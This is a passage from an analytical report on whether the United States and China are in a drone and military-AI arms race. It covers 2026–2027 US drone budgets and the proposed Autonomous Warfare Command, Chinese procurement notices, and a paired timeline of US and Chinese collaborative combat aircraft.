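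Democrats then won the House of Representatives in the November midterm elections. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) called a reconciliation bill "likely off the table". On 23 November Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, said that Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

The remaining source of money was the regular budget. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). In July the full House passed a separate defence policy bill by 216 votes to 212, according to Stassis's *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote* (2026). Policy bills authorise programmes but don't fund them.

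Senate appropriators were more generous. Their bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. It would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to the summary in the committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get about $4 billion, almost 18 times what it received in 2026 but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

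The draft gives a good idea of what the senators thought most urgent.

| Programme | One-time money requested | Regular money in the Senate draft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

The senators also added $5.7 billion, nearly twice what they added for DAWG, for F-35 fighters that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. They may have doubted that such a new office could spend more, or preferred weapons that American forces had just run short of in the war with Iran. They spread the drone money across the armed services. In the Senate's version of the policy bill, another committee would restrict DAWG's funds until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

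Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full budget. A stopgap law holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December and does not extend money from the 2025 reconciliation law, according to *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026). If DAWG's 2026 funds came from regular appropriations, it would receive about $45 million over the 72 days at that rate, less than a thousandth of its fiscal 2027 request.

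*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senate leaders were preparing another stopgap funding bill, possibly with the defence policy bill attached, but a full-year defence budget was still unsettled. Aviation Week's *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes* reports that the White House was looking for a new approach to its defence budget after the midterms.

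Without reconciliation, most of the like-for-like growth could disappear too. The House committee's funding for DAWG, the counter-drone task force and the uncrewed aircraft and vessels listed by the Congressional Research Service totals about $9.3 billion, well below the $16.5 billion the Pentagon requested for drones and counter-drone systems in 2026. The $9.3 billion excludes smaller drone programmes in the services' budgets, so it doesn't prove that spending will fall, but it isn't evidence of a fourfold rise either.

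### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, with powers similar to those of an armed service. It would both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers could work together to keep adapting the drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented this as the lesson of Ukraine. He set up a team to prepare the command over the following year, called Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army.

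The project's leaders set their deadlines in a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). They want to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but under the memo's fallback, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. Money is a more immediate problem, because the start-up funds were supposed to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026).

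Hegseth's plan was one of several. In April, U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for most of Latin America, announced its own autonomous warfare command in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Days later, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command, a lower-ranking kind. DefenseScoop could not establish whether he meant Southern Command's or another one. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a four-star command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. A committee staffer said the idea followed years of debate over how to centralise drone operations.

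The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, ran the Replicator drone programme until Special Operations Command took it over. Project Agincourt's chief executive, Owen West, is on leave from his job as the unit's director. These overlaps look like competition between offices, though they could also be ordinary confusion about which office should handle a new kind of weapon. Either could have happened even if China had no drones.

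### Why the United States is buying

Officials name China mainly when they talk about defence as a whole. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said that the United States must not be complacent while China was rapidly expanding its forces. In their explanatory statement, Senate appropriators listed China first among adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. Cole and the senators were defending budgets of about $1.07 trillion. Fear of China could equally justify buying submarines or missiles, so these statements don't explain why the money should go to drones.

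Officials talk more about Ukraine when they explain the drones themselves. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the 2027 budget with Hurst, told DefenseScoop that the United States had to learn from Ukraine's cheap drone-on-drone fighting to protect its own forces. At a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, a senator praised the US Army in Europe for using lessons from Ukraine to plan a defensive line on NATO's eastern flank, presumably against Russia, with a largely uncrewed "tripwire".

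Iran has also influenced American purchases. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. Bloomberg's article on the request, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), also linked the spending to the American and Israeli war against Iran. But that war began in 2026, and the Pentagon usually takes most of a year to prepare a budget, so the war probably came too late to explain much of the request. LUCAS is better evidence of a response to Iran, because the United States copied it from an Iranian weapon.

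Learning from these wars doesn't count as reciprocity with China. Replicator is the strongest case for reciprocity, since Hicks wanted cheap drones specifically because China had so many ships and missiles. But she was responding to an imbalance that had been growing for years, not to a new Chinese purchase comparable to the German naval plan that changed Churchill's budget in 1912.

The funding that followed doesn't closely match changes in China's activity either. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in 2025, its successor, DAWG, received less than half that in 2026, and the Pentagon then requested $54.6 billion. No official has pointed to a Chinese slowdown and surge that would explain this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pentagon's request for all autonomous systems was already rising sharply in 2026 while DAWG's budget was small. Even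 so, public documents don't connect the size of any American drone order to a particular Chinese one.

Domestic interests in these purchases are easy to find, although most of the evidence is circumstantial. In his written testimony on the 2027 budget, Hegseth asked Congress for money to "restore deterrence, and revitalize our Defense Industrial Base", a foreign motive and a domestic one. The plan to spread DAWG's spending over several years was meant partly to keep factories running. At the March hearing, the senator who described DAWG's work also expected business for drone designers in Oklahoma and California and for parts makers in New Hampshire and Florida.

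Lawmakers have also protected older drones that the Pentagon wanted fewer of. The Pentagon asked for about $60 million for the Gray Eagle, a large army drone, and House appropriators offered about $300 million, five times as much. The Senate's policy bill would limit Reaper retirements and expand the fleet by 2028. Lawmakers may believe these aircraft are still useful, but a threat from China hardly explains the extra money for the Gray Eagle.

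Companies that could profit from the build-up have close access to the people planning it. In September Hegseth made Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons maker Anduril, co-directors of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. The third co-director is Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. The appointments came five months after the drone request, so they can't have caused it. They are evidence of influence, but not of successful lobbying for any particular purchase.

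Some of the planned uses do not involve a military rival. Southern Command wants DAWG's help against "narcoterrorism", its spokesperson told Task & Purpose. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, has criticised the size of the whole $1.5 trillion defence request, though not drone spending in particular. She told the New York Times that the number had no grounding in actual military need, according to Rosenberg and Rainey.

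Foreign threats probably matter more than these domestic interests, but China is only one of them. If China's forces had stopped growing in 2023, the Pentagon would probably still want cheap attack drones and defences against them after watching Ukraine and Iran, but it would have less reason to want thousands of drones in the Pacific.

### The five tests and the American programme

American purchases meet the rivalry criterion for an arms race. The Pentagon aimed Replicator at China from the start, and Hegseth's 2025 memo gave units in the Indo-Pacific priority for small drones.

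It also passes the test of a military object, though the money would also pay for things other than weapons, including training and maintenance. It is unclear how much would go to autonomous weapons. Hurst said that the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems was all for existing systems and technologies, and in many of these a person chooses the target. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, which Defense One's commentary argues becomes impossible when thousands of drones operate at once. The Senate's policy bill would write standards for human judgement and testing into law, so at least some lawmakers expect the question to become pressing.

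Whether the growth is abnormal depends on whether budget requests count. The fourfold rise is far above Wallace's threshold of 10 percent, but it is a rise in what the Pentagon requested. Even if Congress had approved the full $1.5 trillion request, drones and the defences against them would have taken about 5 percent of it.

Wallace measured total military spending, and its growth depends on which 2026 figure is the baseline. The Pentagon received about $1.01 trillion for 2026, including the 2025 reconciliation money, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House committee's $1.07 trillion would be about 6 percent more than that before inflation, while Coons expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion, which would mean almost no growth. The House figure would be 28 percent more than the regular 2026 budget of $838.5 billion, which excludes the reconciliation money.

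Michael's threat to give up traditional weapons is the clearest sign that drones might replace older weapons, which would make the growth in drones more significant. So far, however, the Senate draft gives far more of the rescued money to missiles and F-35s than to drones.

Reciprocity is the feature of an arms race that the American programme shows least clearly. Replicator was a response to China's numerical advantage, but the much larger funding request of 2026 was prompted at least as much by what Americans saw in Ukraine. The evidence suggests that the United States is attempting a build-up and that China is one of the main reasons. The programme would look more like one side of an arms race if Congress funded the drones every year and the Pentagon adjusted its orders in response to changes in China's.

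## China's purchases of drones, swarms and military AI

The Pentagon's requests to Congress for drone spending are public. China announces a total defence budget but doesn't publish how much of it goes on weapons or military research. Outsiders have to work from official speeches, television footage and whatever procurement notices China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), put online. These sources show fairly well what the PLA wants from AI, but they are a poor guide to how much it has bought.

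### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three steps. The first, mechanisation, means modern machinery such as ships, tanks and aircraft. The second, informatisation, connects that machinery through networks and data. The third and newest, "intelligentisation", is the use of AI and other emerging technologies in war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the PLA is now working on the second and third steps together because it believes that the side with better information wins.

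The PLA's core concept for a possible war with the United States is multi-domain precision warfare, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's latest annual report to Congress on Chinese forces. For example, if a Chinese commander wanted to stop a group of American warships, software would merge reports from satellites, ships and drones, identify the warships and pick out the one that the others rely on for communications. The commander would then attack that ship with missiles or jamming, in the hope that the rest could no longer fight as a group.

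China's official goal is for the PLA to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" by 2027, in the report's translation. The PLA should have largely completed its modernisation by 2035, and China wants "world-class forces" by 2049. In 2022 the Communist Party's congress told the country to "study and grasp the characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare".

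These texts set a direction but no quantities, so China could claim to have met the 2027 goal however many autonomous drones it had. The Department of War interprets the goal to mean that the PLA must be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but says China has kept the important requirements secret. In 2024, the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentised warfare.

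### Thousands of procurement notices

The PLA advertises some of its purchases publicly, partly to attract companies that have never worked with it. CSET's researchers have collected both requests for proposals, which describe what a unit wants, and award notices, which name the contract winners.

Their first large study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), used records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains 343 AI-related contract notices. AI and autonomy accounted for about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts in those months, according to a summary in DefenceTalk's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence (AI) Efforts*. CSET thought the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

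Two later studies cover 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines award notices, while Probasco and colleagues examined requests. Both teams used keyword searches and large language models to find notices related to AI. They counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a definition broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and factory robots. Probasco and colleagues also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large share of the documents themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

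*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by the data company Datenna, reports how many procurement announcements had the words "smart" or "intelligence" in their headlines.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Number | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* | April–November 2020 | AI-related contract awards | 343 | Probably over $1.6 billion a year, estimated |
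| Datenna | From 2020 | Headlines with "smart" or "intelligence" | 1,617 | – |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | AI-related award notices | 2,857 | $535.5 million, from the 2,090 notices that gave a value |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | AI-related requests | Over 9,000 | Mostly small budgets, no total |

CSET found 343 AI-related contracts in eight months of 2020 and 1,249 in eight months of 2024. The increase works out to about 38 percent a year, but some of it may only reflect a better search, because the two studies used different methods and drew on different buyers.

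Comparing years within the later study is safer. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. They call this a 16 percent increase, but their own counts give 20 percent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. They left out January to April because many notices from early 2023 were missing, and the omitted months account for about a third of all the money in the dataset. The May-to-December increase is real, but two incomplete years can't establish a trend.

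### What the PLA asked for, and who supplied it

Much of what the PLA requested would help it find things. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for software that recognises submarines from sonar data, tracks ships by combining data from several sensors, and works out the orbits of satellites. The PLA also requested tools to make and detect deepfakes and to predict fog and tides, and it often requested software to help commanders make decisions.

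A few requests directly concern swarms. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for ways to pass data among different kinds of drones in a swarm, or to track several moving objects, such as an enemy's drones. Controlling 80 aircraft at once doesn't necessarily make them a cooperating swarm, since a central computer could direct each one separately.

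Most budgets were small. The average award with a stated value was about $256,000, enough to buy only about five Russian Lancet drones at their estimated price. Many units also wanted a finished product within three to six months. The small budgets and short deadlines suggest the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the military still dominate the top of the market, making up 11 of the 15 leading winners in the award notices. The company with the most contracts was one of the three state-owned giants, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and NORINCO. Newer suppliers also win many contracts. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won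 764 contracts. However, McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures, and many of these firms almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

Public notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system in the dataset. They also can't tell which requests led to something that worked or that soldiers now use. The requests have since disappeared from the web, and CSET doesn't cite individual ones because they are sensitive. Other researchers would have to ask for the documents to check CSET's interpretation.

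### Swarms on television

China shows its drone swarms in public more readily than it releases figures about them. In March 2026 state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a drone swarm from a ground vehicle, with a second vehicle for command and a third for support. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC, one of the biggest winners of AI contracts, sees China moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application". CETC hopes to sell swarm technology, so this is partly advertising, but it also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

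Earlier displays justify the warning. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese companies exhibited truck-mounted drone launchers and aircraft modules for releasing swarms. The Department of War judged the AI features on show to be either aspirations or modest capabilities for narrow tasks. The uncrewed systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or provide other extensive help. Atlas appeared on television sixteen months later and may be better, but edited footage can't show whether its drones choose targets or cope with jamming.

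The PLA also paraded ground robots and aerial and underwater drones in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that a few examples exist, but not how many the PLA has ordered, and the CSET studies contain no count of drones either. China's civilian factories could make a great many, since Chinese suppliers already provide most of the critical electronics in Russian drones. FPRI's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from an American think tank, uses data on the civilian industry as a guide to where Chinese military technology is heading. That is sensible when military data are missing, but the capacity to build a million drones doesn't mean that the PLA has ordered them.

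### Which programme came first

Most of China's effort in drones, swarms and military AI is older than the Pentagon's Replicator program, which dates from August 2023, so Replicator can't have caused it. The Pentagon openly aimed Replicator at China, which would make it an obvious program for China to respond to if it were racing the United States in drones. Defense One reported in 2018 that the PLA was already working on swarm intelligence and on decision software for submarines. Chinese leaders set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019 and announced it in October 2020, and PLA units were buying AI that same year.

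The dates don't rule out that China was responding to earlier American programmes. The same 2018 article described AI and autonomy as crucial to the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for keeping its military advantage through new technology, and said the United States was leading the way. China may have been reacting to that or to the same advances in machine learning that everyone else had noticed, and the article doesn't establish which.

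China could also have changed its plans after 2023. The number of AI contracts rose from 2023 to 2024. The PLA may have been reacting to Replicator, but steady modernisation would produce the same rise. The Department of War reports that PLA researchers want Chinese strategy to respond to what they see as American provocations, but its examples are the 2022 National Defense Strategy and the 2023 National Military Strategy, which are far broader than any drone programme. Chinese officials also objected to American missiles in the Philippines and arms sales to Taiwan.

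The PLA can adapt quickly to new American weapons through its "blue forces", units that play the enemy in exercises and try to copy the American military's current equipment, organisation and tactics. Once American units train with large numbers of cheap drones, a good blue force will need them too, and the Chinese units that face it will want defences against them. This makes a Chinese response to American drones likely eventually, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

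The procurement requests come closest to direct evidence. Probasco and colleagues found that they emphasized countering American advantages, especially submarines, surface ships and satellites. The researchers based this on judgement rather than a count, because many requests were too vague to sort by purpose. They also assumed that the PLA's maritime requests had a military or security use, though some could be for research or safe navigation. The pattern is still plausible, since Chinese planners worry that American submarines are harder to detect than their own.

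But American submarines have been a problem for China for a long time. Replicator was likewise a response to forces China had built up over years. Both countries seem to be responding more to the other's existing forces than to its recent purchases.

### Lessons from Ukraine and weapons against drones

The war in Ukraine has had a more visible influence on the PLA. One unit requested AI software for "rapid intelligent translation of Ukrainian language texts, documents, and images". According to the Department of War, the PLA has tried to apply what it has seen of autonomous systems in the war to its forces and training. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this effort the most systematic of any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from a war that China isn't fighting.

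One of those lessons, according to writers in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, is that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, as a model. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). If the analysts are right, China shares the problem of slow adoption that Scharre sees in the Pentagon.

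The PLA has also been preparing to defend itself against drones. In October 2026, state television showed a PLA brigade fighting off a dense, low-flying swarm in a live-fire drill. Radar found the swarm, lasers and microwave weapons broke up its formation, interceptor drones went after the ones that got through, and guns fired at the rest (Feng, 2026, *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*).

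A brigade might practise this because it expects American swarms around Taiwan, or because it has watched Russia and Ukraine. The PLA's explanation favours the second reason. China Military Online's *Chinese Military's Anti-UAV Toolkits* (2026) introduces the weapons by citing the wide use of drones in "regional conflicts". This is only weak evidence, because a military website may have diplomatic reasons not to name the United States. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) describes brigades trying out their own counter-drone measures and quotes analysts who warn of duplicated effort. That looks more like an army working out a new problem than one carrying out a central plan against a particular American weapon.

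American officials also cite the war in Ukraine to explain their drone budgets, so similar purchases by China and the United States may only reflect lessons from that war.

### Taiwan, modernisation and industry

Planning for Taiwan could explain much of the buying. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a web page describing an article in The Diplomat, mentions PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. Such swarms would be useful against Taiwan's army whatever the United States did. Taiwan is arming too. In August 2026 its legislature passed a six-year budget of $7.3 billion for uncrewed systems, or about $1.2 billion a year, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. China and Taiwan may therefore be a better place to look for a drone race than China and the United States.

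The two rivalries are hard to separate, though, because the most demanding war the PLA plans for is one over Taiwan in which the United States intervenes. A sensor that finds submarines in the Taiwan Strait, for example, is equally useful against Taiwan and the United States.

The timing of China's purchases fits long-term modernisation better than a response to any American programme. China's announced defence budget has risen every year for more than two decades, and intelligentisation follows two earlier stages of the same effort. Chinese leaders believe that AI will bring the next revolution in military affairs. A government that believes this would want military AI for fear of falling behind, even without a particular rival, as Buzan argued about states in general.

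Industrial policy is a third reason. Chinese leaders have tried to bring civilian and military industry closer since Deng Xiaoping's reforms of 1978, and Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015. The aims include more competition among defence companies, which have a reputation for inefficiency. Small public contracts with short deadlines are a reasonable way to bring in new firms, but many requests were limited to bidders with at least three years in operation, which excludes the youngest firms.

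Other motives are more domestic and have little to do with an arms race. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision software partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. PLA units also asked for surveillance technology to use in Tibet and Xinjiang, regions where Beijing fears unrest.

### Claims about Chinese strength

Critics of American threat assessments suspect that they make China look stronger than it is. A formidable rival helps the Pentagon make its case to Congress for money. The Department of War's report to Congress gives these critics some support. Its summary says Beijing is counting on having forces capable of winning a Taiwan war before 2028, but a later chapter says Chinese leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. The summary also says China is accelerating its development of military AI,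 while the chapter on industry contains the much less favorable assessment of the AI at Zhuhai.

The same report discusses Chinese weaknesses at length. By 2025 China had removed or was apparently investigating 8 of the 42 military members of the Party's 2022 Central Committee. Corruption in procurement had contributed to faults such as missile silos with malfunctioning lids. China's forces have also not fought a war for decades. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examine whether the PLA is ready for battle. They spoke to officers and officials from the United States and several of China's neighbours, and devote a chapter to exploiting the PLA's weaknesses.

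Procurement notices can also be misleading. A request for a system that predicts social unrest shows that someone in the PLA wants one, but it may be impossible to build. CSET says it has no information on how well any of these systems perform. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, used the same notices to argue for restricting China's access to American chips, shortly before a committee of Congress discussed bills on the subject in April 2026. The requests name chips from Nvidia and AMD, which supports the argument, but they don't prove that the chips arrived. Datenna reported no significant drop in purchases of AI chips by organisations tied to the PLA after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022.

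Outsiders could also be underestimating China, because its best systems may be ones it never advertises. The critics have good reason to object to treating air-show models and wish lists as working weapons, but they can't show that the secret programmes are weak.

### Growth without a budget

China's announced defence budget grew by 5.2 percent after inflation in 2024, to about $231 billion. That is slightly above Wallace's normal rate and far below his 10 percent threshold. The budget has nearly doubled since 2013, an average increase of a little under 6.5 percent a year, so China does not meet Wallace's growth test on the official figures.

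The official figures are incomplete, however. The Department of War estimates that China actually spent between $304 billion and $377 billion in 2024. The $73 billion gap between those estimates is larger than the Pentagon's whole request for DAWG. If actual spending had risen from the lower figure to the higher one in a single year, it would have grown by 24 percent, well into Wallace's range for a race, even if the announced budget had not changed.

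Estimates of China's weapons buying are also uncertain. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, put China's military procurement in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That would equal more than two-thirds of China's announced budget, which also has to pay for soldiers and training, so either much of the buying is outside the budget or the estimate is too high. A total for one year also can't show growth, and this one doesn't separate drones from other weapons.

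Public contracts for AI alone have a stated value averaging about $268 million a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the announced budget. CSET's estimate for 2020 was six times as much, so the public contracts probably cover only a small part of the spending. The contracts' value rose by 12.5 percent from 2023 to 2024, just above Wallace's threshold, but from a base so low that the rate means very little. It is therefore unknown whether Chinese spending on drones and military AI has grown abnormally. The American half of the comparison is also doubtful, since Congress hadn't funded the large increase the Pentagon requested.

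### The other four tests

Of the criteria for an arms race, rivalry is the easiest to meet. The PLA measures itself against the United States, which PLA writers call the "strong enemy", and the PLA's concept for future war focuses on breaking up American forces. The Pentagon, in turn, began its drone plans with China in mind.

The results are more mixed on the test of a military object. Requests for swarm control and submarine detection clearly pass, but those for fog forecasts and software that monitors soldiers' phones don't, even though the PLA is the buyer. CSET didn't count the requests by task, so outsiders can't tell what share of the 9,000 would help the PLA fight.

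China is preparing for a war against Taiwan and perhaps the United States, which gives it an external motive for military AI. Modernisation, industrial policy and internal security would sustain much of the AI programme even without either opponent. These reasons explain the interest in submarines and satellites less well, and rivalry with the United States probably matters most there.

The case for an arms race is weakest on reciprocity. The PLA seems to choose some types of technology because of American strengths, which is a slow kind of response. But the case lacks an example of China changing the timing or number of its purchases after an American decision, such as an order placed after August 2023 for weapons suited to stopping the drones that Replicator bought. The October drill comes closest, but lasers, microwaves and interceptor drones would work just as well against Taiwan's drones.

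## Uncrewed fighter aircraft in the United States and China

China keeps most of its drone purchases secret, so its whole programme is hard to compare with the American one. Uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters are easier to compare because both countries have shown theirs in public. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and such drones are also known as "loyal wingmen". If the United States and China match each other's weapons type for type, the pattern should be visible in these aircraft.

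### What the software does and what people do

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are large jet drones that could be used for air combat, ground attack, jamming, targeting and reconnaissance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). They could fly ahead of a crewed fighter into airspace covered by enemy missiles, carrying extra sensors or weapons or giving the enemy more targets. The Air Force expects each one to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, and no pilot dies if the enemy shoots it down.

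Software flies collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) and carries out much of their mission. CCAs should be able to conduct strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with "minimal direction" from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The pilots still give the orders, but published descriptions don't specify how detailed those orders must be. If a pilot tells a CCA to clear the sky ahead rather than to attack a particular aircraft, the software chooses the targets and the CCA is an autonomous weapon.

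The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from this software, which will fly them in combat. Six companies are eligible to supply the software, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to supply it for the first CCAs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force owns the technical standard that lets any of the six companies' software run on different aircraft. It plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, though factories are already building the aircraft.

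Chinese plans divide the work in much the same way. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a two-seat stealth fighter, the J-20S. The person in the rear seat would control several drones while the aircraft stays well behind them, with AI helping to process the information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, Chinese state media have predicted that the more advanced drones will be able to strike without human guidance. This prediction doesn't show that China has tested such a weapon.

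### A paired timeline

The first two CCAs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury. The Y marks a prototype. Most of the American dates below come from official announcements, including the Air Force Test Center's. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported the first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory.

Many of the Chinese dates show only when outsiders first saw something. Several come from TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*, which used satellite images and official footage. The last row combines two articles published on the same day, Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) and Newdick's *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (2026).

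| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | A GJ-11 prototype flies |
| 2019 | The experimental XQ-58A Valkyrie flies | A redesigned GJ-11 appears as a mock-up at a Beijing parade |
| 2021–2022 | – | Models of the FH-97 and FH-97A appear at the Zhuhai air show |
| 2023 | An official describes plans for 1,000 CCAs | – |
| April 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win contracts to build test aircraft | – |
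| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A flies | Three GJ-11s appear at an air base in Tibet |
| September 2025 | – | Beijing parades several new types |
| October 2025 | The YFQ-44A flies | – |
| November 2025 | – | An official film shows the GJ-11 flying with crewed jets |
| February 2026 | The Air Force announces weapons integration tests | – |
| June 2026 | Both companies win production contracts | – |
| July 2026 | The first Ohio-built Fury leaves the production line | – |
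| November 2026 | – | China publicises the GJ-11's first live-fire strike |
| December 2026 | Report of a YFQ-42 launching an air-to-air missile | A full-size FH-97A appears, with images of it in flight testing |

When the Air Force awarded the production contracts, it planned to have more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The unit price is classified, but the colonel in charge said the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal, which works out to less than about $30 million.

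At $30 million each, 500 aircraft would cost $15 billion. The Air Force requested close to $1 billion to start buying them in fiscal 2027, according to GovCon Wire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts*. That would pay for about 33 aircraft. Buying 500 in the six budgets from 2027 to 2032 would take an average of 83 a year, at $2.5 billion a year, so the new target depends on much larger orders later. The aircraft are also still maturing. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and test flights stopped for about six weeks until its maker had a software fix.

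The GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, is China's most advanced aircraft of this kind, as far as outsiders can tell. Three of them spent a month at Shigatse in Tibet, which TWZ took as a strong sign that China was at least testing them for operations. CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) reported the official unveiling. According to the South China Morning Post, the film shows the drone flying ahead of a J-20 and a jamming aircraft while a fighter pilot says over the radio that he is already collaborating with it.

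A year later, China publicised the GJ-11's live-fire strike and its operations with J-16 and J-20 fighters (Newdick, 2026, *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*). The footage is good evidence that the aircraft flies and can carry weapons, but not of how much it does by itself.

The types shown at the September 2025 parade are much harder to assess. Chen's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* counts two new combat drones and two new CCAs. An analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that China was working on five types, A to E, and that type C was missing from the parade. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists type C among the aircraft shown. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* attributes one large drone's name, "Unmanned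 Air Superiority Fighter", to unofficial claims.

A Chinese general said before the parade that everything on display would be in active service. Aita largely accepted this. He thought one new stealth drone was very likely entering mass production and that China might deploy such aircraft before the United States.

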